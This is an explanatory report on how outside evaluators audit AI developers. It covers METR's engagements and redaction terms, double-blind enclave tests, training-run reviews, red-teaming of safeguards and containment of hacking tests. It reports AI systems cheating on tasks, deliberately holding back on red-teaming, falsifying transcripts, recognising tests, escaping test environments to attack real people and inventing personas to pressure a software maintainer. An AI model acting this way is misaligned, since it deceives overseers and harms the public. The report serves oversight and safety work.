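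The cost estimates may be too low for some work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that computing credits for the Hugging Face inquiry came to about $400,000. Even without salaries, that is within the estimated range for a complete AAL-1 audit. The inquiry involved unusually long records, but other auditors will also need AI agents to read logs that are too long for people.

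### Three engagements and their terms

METR has published enough about its procedures to compare three engagements closely. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the earliest.

| | Anthropic's sabotage report, 2025 | Four-company assessment, 2026 | OpenAI and Hugging Face inquiry, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether Anthropic's argument about two Claude models was sound | Risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | The agents' behaviour from 26 June to 13 July |
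| Access | Unredacted report, internal review, written answers, one formal staff interview | Each company's most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and confidential information about monitoring | About 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, conversations with nine researchers |
| Time | 20 August to 28 October | 16 February to 16 March | Six days on site over three visits |
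| Veto | Anthropic reviewed the text before publication under a non-disclosure agreement | None over the public report, but a company could leave silently | None stated, but OpenAI reviewed the text |
| Redaction | Anthropic made no changes to METR's review | Each company could remove or anonymise its own confidential information | OpenAI could remove any confidential information except the general scope and terms |

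In the 2025 review, METR examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against the company's wishes. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions behind the argument. One was that training had not rewarded the model for hiding suspicious reasoning. If it had, the model's chain of thought would be poor evidence of what the model was doing. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model to hide such reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

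This correction is good evidence for letting outsiders ask questions, since a reader of the published report could not have prompted it. It also shows how much METR depended on Anthropic's answers. To check them, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen what the company had written. Anthropic invited volunteers, and METR managed to interview one, whose account broadly matched the checklist, though a single interview can't rule out much. METR also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models.

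METR agreed that the risk was low. An earlier draft of its review listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems with Anthropic's report, and the final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. Readers of the final version can't see most of what changed. METR (2026) handled this better when it reviewed a later Anthropic risk report, publishing both the original and updated reviews with an appendix on the differences.

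In the four-company assessment, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its confidential details could appear in public. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but METR showed it to them as a courtesy a week before the planned publication date. This was an improvement on earlier agreements, which required METR to submit some reports for approval. However, a company could withdraw without any announcement, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left after seeing a bad private report. METR acknowledges that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Naming every participant at the start would let readers see who withdrew, although some companies might then decline to join.

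The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had more raw material but less time. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They told OpenAI that this set was incomplete, and for their third visit it supplied 1,196, chosen by a simpler and broader search. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random from the agents' shared message board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Other auditors could use the same technique, because a company that hands over only selected records will usually leave traces of the missing ones elsewhere.

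A checker with complete records can still be misled. METR found that the agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though only in small and obvious experiments. The investigators also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, whose mistakes they sometimes took a while to notice. They could not rule out that the agents doing the reading had misled them.

The agreed scope left out how the behaviour arose during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the dates in scope as 7 to 13 July. METR mostly examined that period, but the scope OpenAI set covered a longer one. OpenAI published its own account on the same day as METR. METR had not seen that account beforehand and did not check its claims, so METR's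 report does not confirm OpenAI's account.

### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

Six METR staff now have employee-like access at Anthropic. The company announced this in October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators*, which compares them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

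Someone who spends months inside a company can notice things that nobody thought to put in a scope document, and can compare what staff do with what the policy requires. But unlike bank examiners, who work for the regulator and can't be removed by the bank, METR and the others are there because the companies invited them. OpenAI's agreed scopes may also leave gaps between its assessors. Each could do its own part well while nobody examined, for example, the filters on a partner's cloud.

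### How redaction can become a veto

Almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company is confidential. A company that may remove any confidential information from a report can therefore come close to vetoing it, even after giving up the formal right to do so. In the Hugging Face inquiry, the private report to OpenAI included more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others.

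Evaluators can reduce the harm that redactions do by describing them. Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the cuts to its 2025 sabotage report. METR considered what kind of material Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were good, whether the cuts balanced secrecy fairly against the public interest, and whether they affected any disagreement between METR and Anthropic. METR concluded that the cuts were justified. It also persuaded Anthropic to summarise some information about differences between the models, because readers needed it to follow the argument.

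The two 2026 reports instead begin with a short statement that, except where the text says so, the companies removed nothing important to the conclusions. This gives METR some bargaining power, because a company that cuts something important risks a public note about it. But METR alone decides what is important. In the four-company report, companies removed several interesting supporting details without any note.

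METR also acknowledges softer pressures on what it publishes. It left some unflattering claims out of the four-company report because they were neither well supported nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but avoiding comparisons is harder to defend because a buyer or regulator may need to know which company monitors its agents best. In the OpenAI inquiry, the investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders, and they say this influenced their editing. They stand by their conclusions in both reports.

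Better terms would let the company remove only trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, and would require the report to mark every cut. If the two sides disagreed about a cut, a third party could decide. The company should be able to delay publication to fix a weakness before attackers read about it, but only up to a fixed limit, so that it can't postpone the report until people lose interest.

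In return, evaluators have to show that they can keep secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects the developer, but fewer colleagues can challenge the evaluators' reasoning. METR had this problem in 2025, when at first only a small team could see Anthropic's draft. Anthropic later let the team share it with the rest of METR's core staff.

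### The double-blind test of a Gemini model

Some of the mistrust between developers and evaluators has a technical remedy. When an evaluator tests a model through the developer's API, the developer receives the questions in plain text and could train a later model on them, even by accident. If the developer hands over the model's weights, it risks losing its most valuable asset. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) report the first test of a commercial model in which each side used hardware encryption to keep its secrets from the other. Many of them work for the organisations that took part, including Google, AVERI and OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software.

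The test ran in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip can also sign a fingerprint of the software that is running, and this fingerprint changes if anyone alters the software. Checking it, a process known as attestation, tells both sides what will happen to their data before they send any. The procedure has seven steps:

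1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs them. The evaluator prepares its questions and test code.
2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives it only one special power, to switch the enclave off.
3. Each side asks the enclave for its signed fingerprint and compares it with the expected one.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, the two sides can exchange dummy versions of the model or test to practise on.
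5. Each side uploads its real material and may hide confidential parts of its code.
6. Each side reviews what it can see of the other's code. A program checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Both sides then approve the run.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever side they agreed should have them.

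In the pilot, published on 27 August 2026, AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fast Google model. The questions came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and no model had ever processed them. They covered dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Only AVERI could decrypt the questions and answers, and its staff graded the answers. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the Singapore AI Safety Institute then ran a second test with its own questions.

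Google's announcement is more confident than the technical report. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". But Trask and colleagues explain that the sixth step was incomplete. Gemini depended on proprietary code that the engineers could not replace in time, so nobody could inspect all of it or check it against the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint, because each build includes private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

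These gaps matter because the design assumes that the cloud provider and the chip maker won't work together to cheat the user. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the company under test. The arrangement still protected AVERI much better against an accidental leak than a contract would have, but AVERI had to trust Google not to cheat deliberately. An independent cloud provider and an outside attestation service would reduce that dependence.

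Even a perfect enclave could verify only what ran inside it, not that customers get the same model with the same filters. The public also didn't learn how safe the model was, because AVERI gave Google a confidential report and, as MINT Research notes, nobody published a score.

The pilot was still a large advance on a 2024 trial by Anthropic and AISI, which used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5%, based on measurements by the chip maker Nvidia, and found legal agreements and code review a greater obstacle. The test also ran on a single chip, whereas the largest models need many, so the method is still unproven on the models that matter most. If it works on those, the auditor in the biological example could keep its 60 requests secret and reuse them on the next model.

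### Inspecting the training run

Training was outside the scope of the inquiry at OpenAI, so the inquiry could describe what the agents did in July but not why the model was inclined to do it. This was a serious omission. MINT Research reports that OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model involved and found that complex cheating had become more common during the run and that training had then reinforced it. No outsider has checked this account as part of the inquiry.

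Apollo Research had called for this kind of check a month earlier, in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments*. Evaluators normally test a model at the end of training. Apollo is concerned about scheming, in which a model hides its aims from its overseers. Apollo expects signs of scheming to become more common partway through training, then disappear as the model learns to keep them out of its written reasoning or as developers train them away. A test of the final model could then find no signs of scheming even though the model still had hidden aims.

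MINT Research describes three kinds of access that Apollo wants. Evaluators would test checkpoints, the saved versions of a model from different stages of training. They would also examine the training data, tasks and rewards, because a model that fakes good behaviour on an evaluator's questions may or may not have done so in training. Finally, they would review the developer's decisions, including what it changed when it saw a warning sign. Each correction might be reasonable on its own, but a developer that repeatedly responds to alarming reasoning by training on better-looking examples may teach the model to write reassuring text. Anthropic's corrected answer to METR in 2025 shows that a developer can misjudge this pressure in its own training.

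There is some evidence that a model's inclinations change during a training run. In July 2026 Apollo tested checkpoints of an OpenAI model that had been trained for capabilities but not for safety. In one scenario, which involved breaking a promise, a late checkpoint chose what the automated grader would reward over what the developers would want 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one. This supports looking at more than one checkpoint, but it does not establish Apollo's central claim that dangerous behaviour appears and then vanishes before release.

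Developers already do some of this work. Anthropic checked training tasks for its Mythos Preview model before using them, but said that it had not measured how well the checks worked and that it had missed some problems. Outsiders also get limited access. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent tests of early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4, and Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment in which Apollo compared GPT-5.6 Sol with pre-release checkpoints. Neither is a review of the training data and the developer's decisions.

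Secrecy is the main objection, since training data and reward design are among a developer's most valuable trade secrets. Apollo suggests starting with an outdated training run, or with only the data between two nearby checkpoints that behave differently. It adds that evaluators could work while training continues, so they need not delay a release. Apollo has an interest in the idea because it hopes to do these assessments itself, but an outdated run would be an easy way to test whether the idea works.

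### What a report should contain

Readers who can't see the evidence need to know what the evaluator could and couldn't examine, but *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most of the evaluation reports it reviewed left out important context, such as the auditors' level of access to the model, their backgrounds and their conflicts of interest. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard, STREAM, under which developers would disclose what their tests of dangerous abilities measure, how they ran them and how the results affected decisions. The standard starts with chemical and biological tests.

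For the company in the biological example, an adequate report might contain the following entries:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | We tested the chat app and the API, using the model, filters and prompts on file on 1 March. |
| Exclusions | By agreement, we did not test the partner's cloud, attacks by trained biologists or theft of the weights. |
| Refused access | We asked for six months of filter logs and received two. We can't say whether the filters ran throughout the other four. |
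| Redactions | The company removed two passages about how its filters work. We have marked both, and neither affects our conclusions. |
| Confidence | This is an AAL-1 audit. Four testers failed to evade the safeguards in 30 days. We relied on the company's word that its list of access routes is complete. |
| Expiry | Our conclusions lapse on 1 September, or sooner if the company changes the model, filters or prompts. |

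The report should list what both sides agreed to exclude at the start separately from what the company later refused to provide. Both sides may have good reasons for an exclusion, such as a shortage of time, but a refusal means that the company withheld evidence the evaluator thought was necessary. If the report doesn't mention the refusal, readers can't tell whether "we found no problem" means that the evaluator looked carefully or that it wasn't able to look.

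The report should also name the evaluators, explain their methods and disclose who paid for the work. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Under their proposal, the public would get a summary or redacted version. The full report would go to the company's board and executives, so that the board couldn't later claim it didn't know about problems such as missing logs, and in some cases to regulators.

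An expiry date alone is not enough, because a company could replace its filters the day after the report appears. The company will usually be the first to know that the conclusions no longer apply, so its contract with the auditor should require it to report such changes within a few days. The auditor can then mark the published conclusions as out of date.

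## Testing whether a safeguard works

In the biological example, the auditor reported that four testers had failed to evade the safeguards in 30 days. If each tester had an even chance of succeeding in that time, all four would still fail in about one in 16 such tests. At 95% confidence, the result can't rule out a success rate as high as 53%. The result is stronger evidence if the testers were much more skilled than the novices they stood in for, and weaker if they had poor tools or too little money.

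### From the attacker's budget to the retest

The tester first sets limits on the attacker's money, time, accounts, computing power and software. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* proposes giving the red team extra advantages because a real attacker may put in far more effort than any test allows. It also proposes that the team work separately from the people who built the safeguards, to avoid shared blind spots. The tester should record each advantage, such as a description of how the filters work, because a jailbreak that depends on inside information is less alarming than one that any customer could find.

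Next, the tester sends the harmful requests to a version of the model with its safeguards off. If this version can't answer them either, the protected model's failure to give dangerous answers doesn't show that its safeguards work. The tester also uses the unprotected answers as a standard for grading. Clymer and colleagues score each reply from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model gives. A vague answer that would still save an attacker some time gets a score in between.

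Outside testers have evaluated OpenAI's models in cybersecurity and biology both with and without safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Many published results cover only tests without safeguards. For example, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) measured how well the models, with their safeguards disabled, could break into a simulated company network. AISI warned that the results don't reflect how the models perform with safeguards on.

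With the safeguards back on, the tester first sends the harmful requests without disguise, then attacks adaptively, studying each response and changing approach as a real attacker would. A fixed list of old attacks shows only whether the developer has dealt with those attacks. For each tester, Clymer and colleagues plot the total number of requests answered against hours worked. One tester might get a single answer after two days and no more, while another might get nothing for a week, then find a universal jailbreak and collect all 60 answers in an afternoon.

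The tester also sends harmless requests to see how many the safeguards block by mistake. The developer then repairs what the testers broke, and they test everything again. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

| Measure | Safeguards off | First test | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered when sent plainly, out of 60 | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful requests answered under adaptive attack, out of 60 | Not tested | 52, by day 9 | 3, by day 30 |
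| Ordinary harmless requests blocked, out of 10,000 | 0 | 20 | 150 |
| Harmless biology questions blocked, out of 500 | 0 | 35 | 210 |

If the tester had sent only plain requests, the safeguards would have scored perfectly. The adaptive attack disproved the company's 30-day claim on day 9. After the repair, the tester got only 3 of the 60 answers in 30 days, but the filters now block 42% of harmless biology questions, up from 7%. Biology students and doctors would complain, and the company would probably loosen the filters. The tester would then have to repeat the adaptive attack, because the figures in the last column would no longer apply.

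In a retest, the testers should try the original jailbreak, variations on it and entirely new attacks. The easiest repair is to block the exact jailbreak they reported, which may leave the underlying weakness in place. After AISI's red team reports a problem, companies "try to fix it, report something back to us", says Xander Davies, who leads the team, in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Even after such a report, the people who found the problem should attack the safeguard again.

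Testing also has to continue after release. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer adds newly discovered jailbreaks to its training data and updates its models every 24 hours. Its red team keeps looking for weaknesses and monitors black markets and social media for new methods. The developer buys jailbreaks if they become cheap enough for a novice to afford.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

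The number of attacks a filter stops does not show whether it works well without the number of harmless requests it refuses, because a filter that blocked every request would stop every attack. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports thousands of hours of red-teaming. An early version of Anthropic's filters showed that a defence against universal jailbreaks was feasible, but it refused too many requests for practical use.

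Even a low rate of false alarms causes trouble when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 99 of the harmful requests but also blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones, or about 50,000 a day. Only about one blocked request in 500 is then harmful. Staff who review blocked requests would spend nearly all their time on harmless ones, and might start to dismiss the alarms.

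The tester should measure the filter's false alarms on two sets of requests. A random sample of ordinary traffic shows how much the filter annoys most customers. A set of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as questions from a microbiology course, shows how well the filter distinguishes the two. The false alarm rate can be low on the first set and high on the second, because most customers never ask about microbes.

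### What 3,000 blocked requests prove

The failure rate is the share of harmful requests that get a useful answer. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound, the tester looks for the p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system blocks all 3,000 harmful requests in a test, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%. At that rate, 1,000 of every million harmful requests would still get through. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure. If the system fails three times in 3,000 trials, the best estimate of its failure rate is 0.1%, but the upper bound rises to about 0.26%.

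The trials also have to be independent, and in large tests they often aren't. A tester might write 100 requests and reword each one 30 times to reach 3,000. If the filter treats all the rewordings of a request alike, the tester has run only 100 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 3%. A report should therefore give the number of distinct requests as well as the total.

The bound applies only to requests like those in the test, so it does not hold when attackers adapt. Suppose a filter misses one in 10,000 of the tester's requests. An attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse it, and nearly every request may then succeed. Attackers can also keep trying until something works. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

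Failure rates are still useful for comparing two versions of a filter or noticing that an update has made it worse. They also suit harms caused by many ordinary users who make little effort to evade safeguards. When the threat is a few determined attackers, such as the novices in the biological example, a tester needs to know how much work a successful attack takes.

### Hours to a universal jailbreak

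The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models over six months. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement. The figure is from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on research into more than 30 systems.

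The increase helps because extra hours discourage some attackers and give the company more time to notice the rest. But seven hours is one working day for an expert. The 30 days in the company's claim refers to a novice, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. A novice might need weeks to do what an expert does in a day, or might find the expert's method online and need ten minutes.

Protection also varied by type of misuse within a single model. AISI's experts needed about 5 hours to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes to get past its safeguards against other kinds of harmful request. A company could truthfully quote the 5-hour figure and still mislead a buyer concerned about fraud. Davies also found that models with public weights were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

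More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the gains in resistance to developers' effort and investment, including separate filters and extra training. A buyer therefore has no reason to assume that a developer's next model will be safer just because it is more capable.

Joint tests with developers have led to repairs, including to Anthropic's filters and GPT-5.5. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that its biosecurity red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks. In October 2026, AISI reported on a different safeguard, removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models. It found that the filtering was effective and selective, but that further training could undo it.

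In a July 2026 assessment, CAISI and AISI found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was behind the leading closed US models at hacking. A weaker model may need less protection, but a buyer can't judge from this capability test how well Kimi K3's refusals would hold.

The number of hours spent attacking a safeguard needs as much context as a failure rate. A report should state how many testers worked on the attack, how experienced they were, whether they had seen an earlier version, and whether they worked in parallel. Ten experts working in parallel for seven hours spend 70 hours in total. Automated attacks make comparisons harder because software can do in an hour what once took a person a week, so a report should give the computing cost alongside the hours.

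### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

One successful attack is enough to disprove a claim that no attack will succeed. An attack may fail because the safeguard is strong, but it may also fail because the testers lacked skill, time, money or the right idea.

Suppose an auditor thinks a safeguard is equally likely to be weak or strong, and that testers would break a weak one 60% of the time and a strong one never. If the testers break it, the auditor knows it is weak. If they fail, the chance that it is weak drops from 50% to 29%. If they had so little time that they would break a weak safeguard only 20% of the time, a failure would lower that chance only to 44%.

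This makes short tests a serious problem. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some evaluators said they were getting far less time with models before release, and that rising computing costs were also a strain. A rushed test is less likely to produce a jailbreak, so a company can benefit from giving outside experts too little time and then announcing that they found no serious problem.

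When testers use an AI model to attack another AI system and it finds no weakness, the model may not have tried. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that OpenAI discovered GPT-6 Astra had quietly held back on internal red-teaming tasks, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed this. Testers can check by first giving the attacking model a system with a known weakness. If it doesn't find that one, its failure against the real system is only weak evidence that the system is secure.

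A successful attack also needs checking before anyone relies on it. A model can give a confident, frightening answer that wouldn't work in a laboratory, so someone with the right expertise has to compare it with what the unprotected model says. In the tests behind *Constitutional Classifiers*, attackers tended to exploit weaknesses in how the researchers graded answers more than in the filters. A developer may reasonably dispute such a result, but it should have to show what was wrong with the grading rather than simply dismiss the attack as unrealistic.

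### How the surrounding software changes the result

A model's performance depends partly on its harness, the software that gives it tools, keeps its notes and lets it retry after a mistake. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better in the company's simulated hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier work while keeping the relevant details. A tester who used a simpler harness would have underestimated the danger.

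Budgets have a similar effect. In AISI's simulated attacks on computer networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the result was a lower bound on what the models could do. OpenAI recommends that evaluators label such results as lower bounds.

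When AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to build their own attack software. The software let them apply a jailbreak throughout long tasks, and the jailbreak worked on all the harmful hacking requests that OpenAI had supplied. A tester who only typed requests into a chat window could have shown at most that the safeguards resist simple prompting.

OpenAI advises testers to match the test to the attacker. If a company claims that its safeguards stop experts, the tester should use the best attack that an expert could plausibly mount on the stated budget. A much larger budget would exaggerate the risk. The tester should also report the expected cost of each success. At $5 an attempt, even an attack that works only 2% of the time costs about $250 per success, so the novice with $30,000 could afford about 120 successes.

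To compare companies, a tester needs to use the same harness and budget for each, so that any difference in scores is due to the systems. But a standard harness may suit one model better than another, and it usually won't bring out the worst each can do. A regulator who wants to know both which company is safer and whether either is safe enough will need a separate test for each question.

OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders test its products, but most of this advice would make the tests harder to pass. Its request that evaluators run at least a baseline test of its models through Codex calls for more caution. Testing with Codex is realistic because many customers use it, but an evaluator who used nothing else would depend on OpenAI's own software to find flaws in OpenAI's models.

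### Models that recognise a test

A test is most useful if the model behaves as it would for real users. Clymer and colleagues list this among the assumptions of their safety case. It may be getting harder to spot when a model behaves differently under test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that the institute's pre-release tests indicate that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

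A model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested, so its good behaviour then is weaker evidence of how it would treat real users. This problem mostly affects safeguards that rely on the model's own decisions, such as refusal training. An ordinary filter is a separate program that screens text the same way whether or not the model suspects a test. If a model refuses more often when it suspects a test, a tester who measures refusal training and filters together might overestimate how much protection the system provides in real use.

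Apollo Research tested for the opposite problem, sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly. It told GPT-5.5, in effect, that high scores might lead its developer to remove its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered nearly everything correctly. OpenAI's playbook reports that Apollo found moderate or stronger signs of test awareness in 52% of these samples and in none of the control samples. The scores are reassuring, but the model may have answered honestly because it suspected that its honesty was being tested.

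Disguising a test is difficult. When AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sealed test environment, the agent named the institute and identified one of its human operators, despite AISI's initial countermeasures. Testers can remove obvious clues, mix test requests with realistic harmless work and compare results with samples of real use, but a model may still notice that it is being tested. A tester with access to the model's written reasoning should report how often that reasoning mentioned being tested, and give the results with and without those cases.

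Bad behaviour is informative even if the model thinks it is in a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated an AISI hacking test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a problem. A developer should therefore not be able to dismiss a bad result because the model called the situation fake.

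### Models that cheat

Developers use capability tests to decide how much protection a model needs, but cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same standard software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

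The estimate then depended on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI progress. This judgement is reasonable, but much less independent than a measurement would have been. The same problem had occurred on a smaller scale with an earlier model, GPT-5.4, whose estimate fell from about 13 hours to about 6 once reviewers removed the successes it had gained by cheating.

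METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents inside the company, and OpenAI had told METR about them, so the monitoring might catch worse behaviour too. METR said it could become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a falling cheating rate reflects better behaviour without also seeing how the developer trained and monitored the model.

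The problem affects more than one company. Every model in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* tried to cheat at least some of the time. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and they often hadn't mentioned it in their written reasoning. AISI uses an automated monitor to find suspicious runs, and people review transcripts before it publishes a capability result. CAISI has also found agents cheating in its evaluations and has built a tool to search old transcripts for cheating.

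Testers need the same checks when an AI agent attacks a safeguard. If the agent claims to have obtained a dangerous answer, it may have got past the filter, found the answer on the internet or tampered with the scoring. Only the first is a failure of the safeguard. Testers have to read transcripts to tell which happened, and this takes time, which is one more reason why a few days of testing before a launch are not enough.

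### When a test harms outsiders

In one of AISI's hacking tests, a mistake had made the task impossible. The model tried to break into the institute's testing systems by running code on an outside service. It did no damage, but a more serious incident followed in July 2026.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which AI agents tried to break into simulated computer networks. AISI had given them internet access, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had disabled the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the simulation and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, then invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer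 refused.

AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. The attempts at serious harm failed, partly because members of the public were careful. Counting the 10 runs as 10 separate decisions to misbehave would be misleading, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used.

Another incident involved Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills for OpenAI and others. OpenAI (2026) reports that Irregular told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. A fictional target in the exercise happened to have the same name as a real website. A model broke into the real site, apparently treating it as part of the test, and used login details it found there.

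These incidents came in the same month as the break-in at Hugging Face. A tester who switches off safeguards to measure a dangerous ability creates some of the danger that the safeguards are there to prevent. The tester therefore owes a duty of care to people who never agreed to take part. The incidents suggest several specific duties:

| What went wrong | What the tester should do |
|---|---|
| AISI left internet access open | Justify each connection and block the rest |
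| Irregular believed its system was offline | Try to reach the internet from inside it before every test |
| A made-up target shared a real site's name | Check names and use addresses that can't lead outside |
| Nobody was watching for out-of-scope actions live | Monitor each run and give someone the power to stop it |
| Errors made tasks appear impossible | Confirm that the intended solution works |
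| AISI hadn't told agents how to use the internet | Set clear limits, but assume that an agent may ignore them |

Australia's official guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026), adds that testers should use login credentials that expire quickly and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It warns against relying only on instructions to the model or on the model's built-in safeguards. AISI (2026) likewise says that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. As the Irregular case shows, an agent that wrongly believes a website is fictional may attack it even if it would never knowingly attack a real one.

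Better containment takes time. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident and had resumed most of its evaluation work by 1 October. By then it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and redesigned its tests. Evaluators with less money may struggle to do the same, so whoever commissions a test should budget for containment as well as for the attack.

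A tester can avoid most of the danger by simulating everything. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), other AI models played the computers, websites and people that the agent encountered, so no real person was at risk. GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. But a simulation may give a model more clues that nothing is real, which makes good behaviour harder to interpret. Testers can reasonably start with simulations and use live connections only for questions that a simulation can't answer.

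When something goes wrong, the tester should quickly tell the people affected, the developer and anyone else running similar tests. AISI notified GitHub, the platform its agents had misused, and published its findings within weeks. But OpenAI says it heard from AISI only on 3 August, six days after the discovery. During that time, another evaluator could have run the same model with the same permissions. Contracts between developers and evaluators should set a deadline for the first warning, perhaps 24 hours, even if the details take longer to establish.

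## Checking that the safeguard is on everywhere and stays on

In the biological example, the company said its filters screen every request in the app, the API and the partner's cloud. Suppose a red team with enough skill, time and money attacks the filters on the API for 30 days, and the filters hold. This would support the company's claim for only one of the three routes, in one configuration, during those 30 days.

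### Four ways a correct test can mislead

Brundage and colleagues describe four "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about one part of a company but wrong about the whole.

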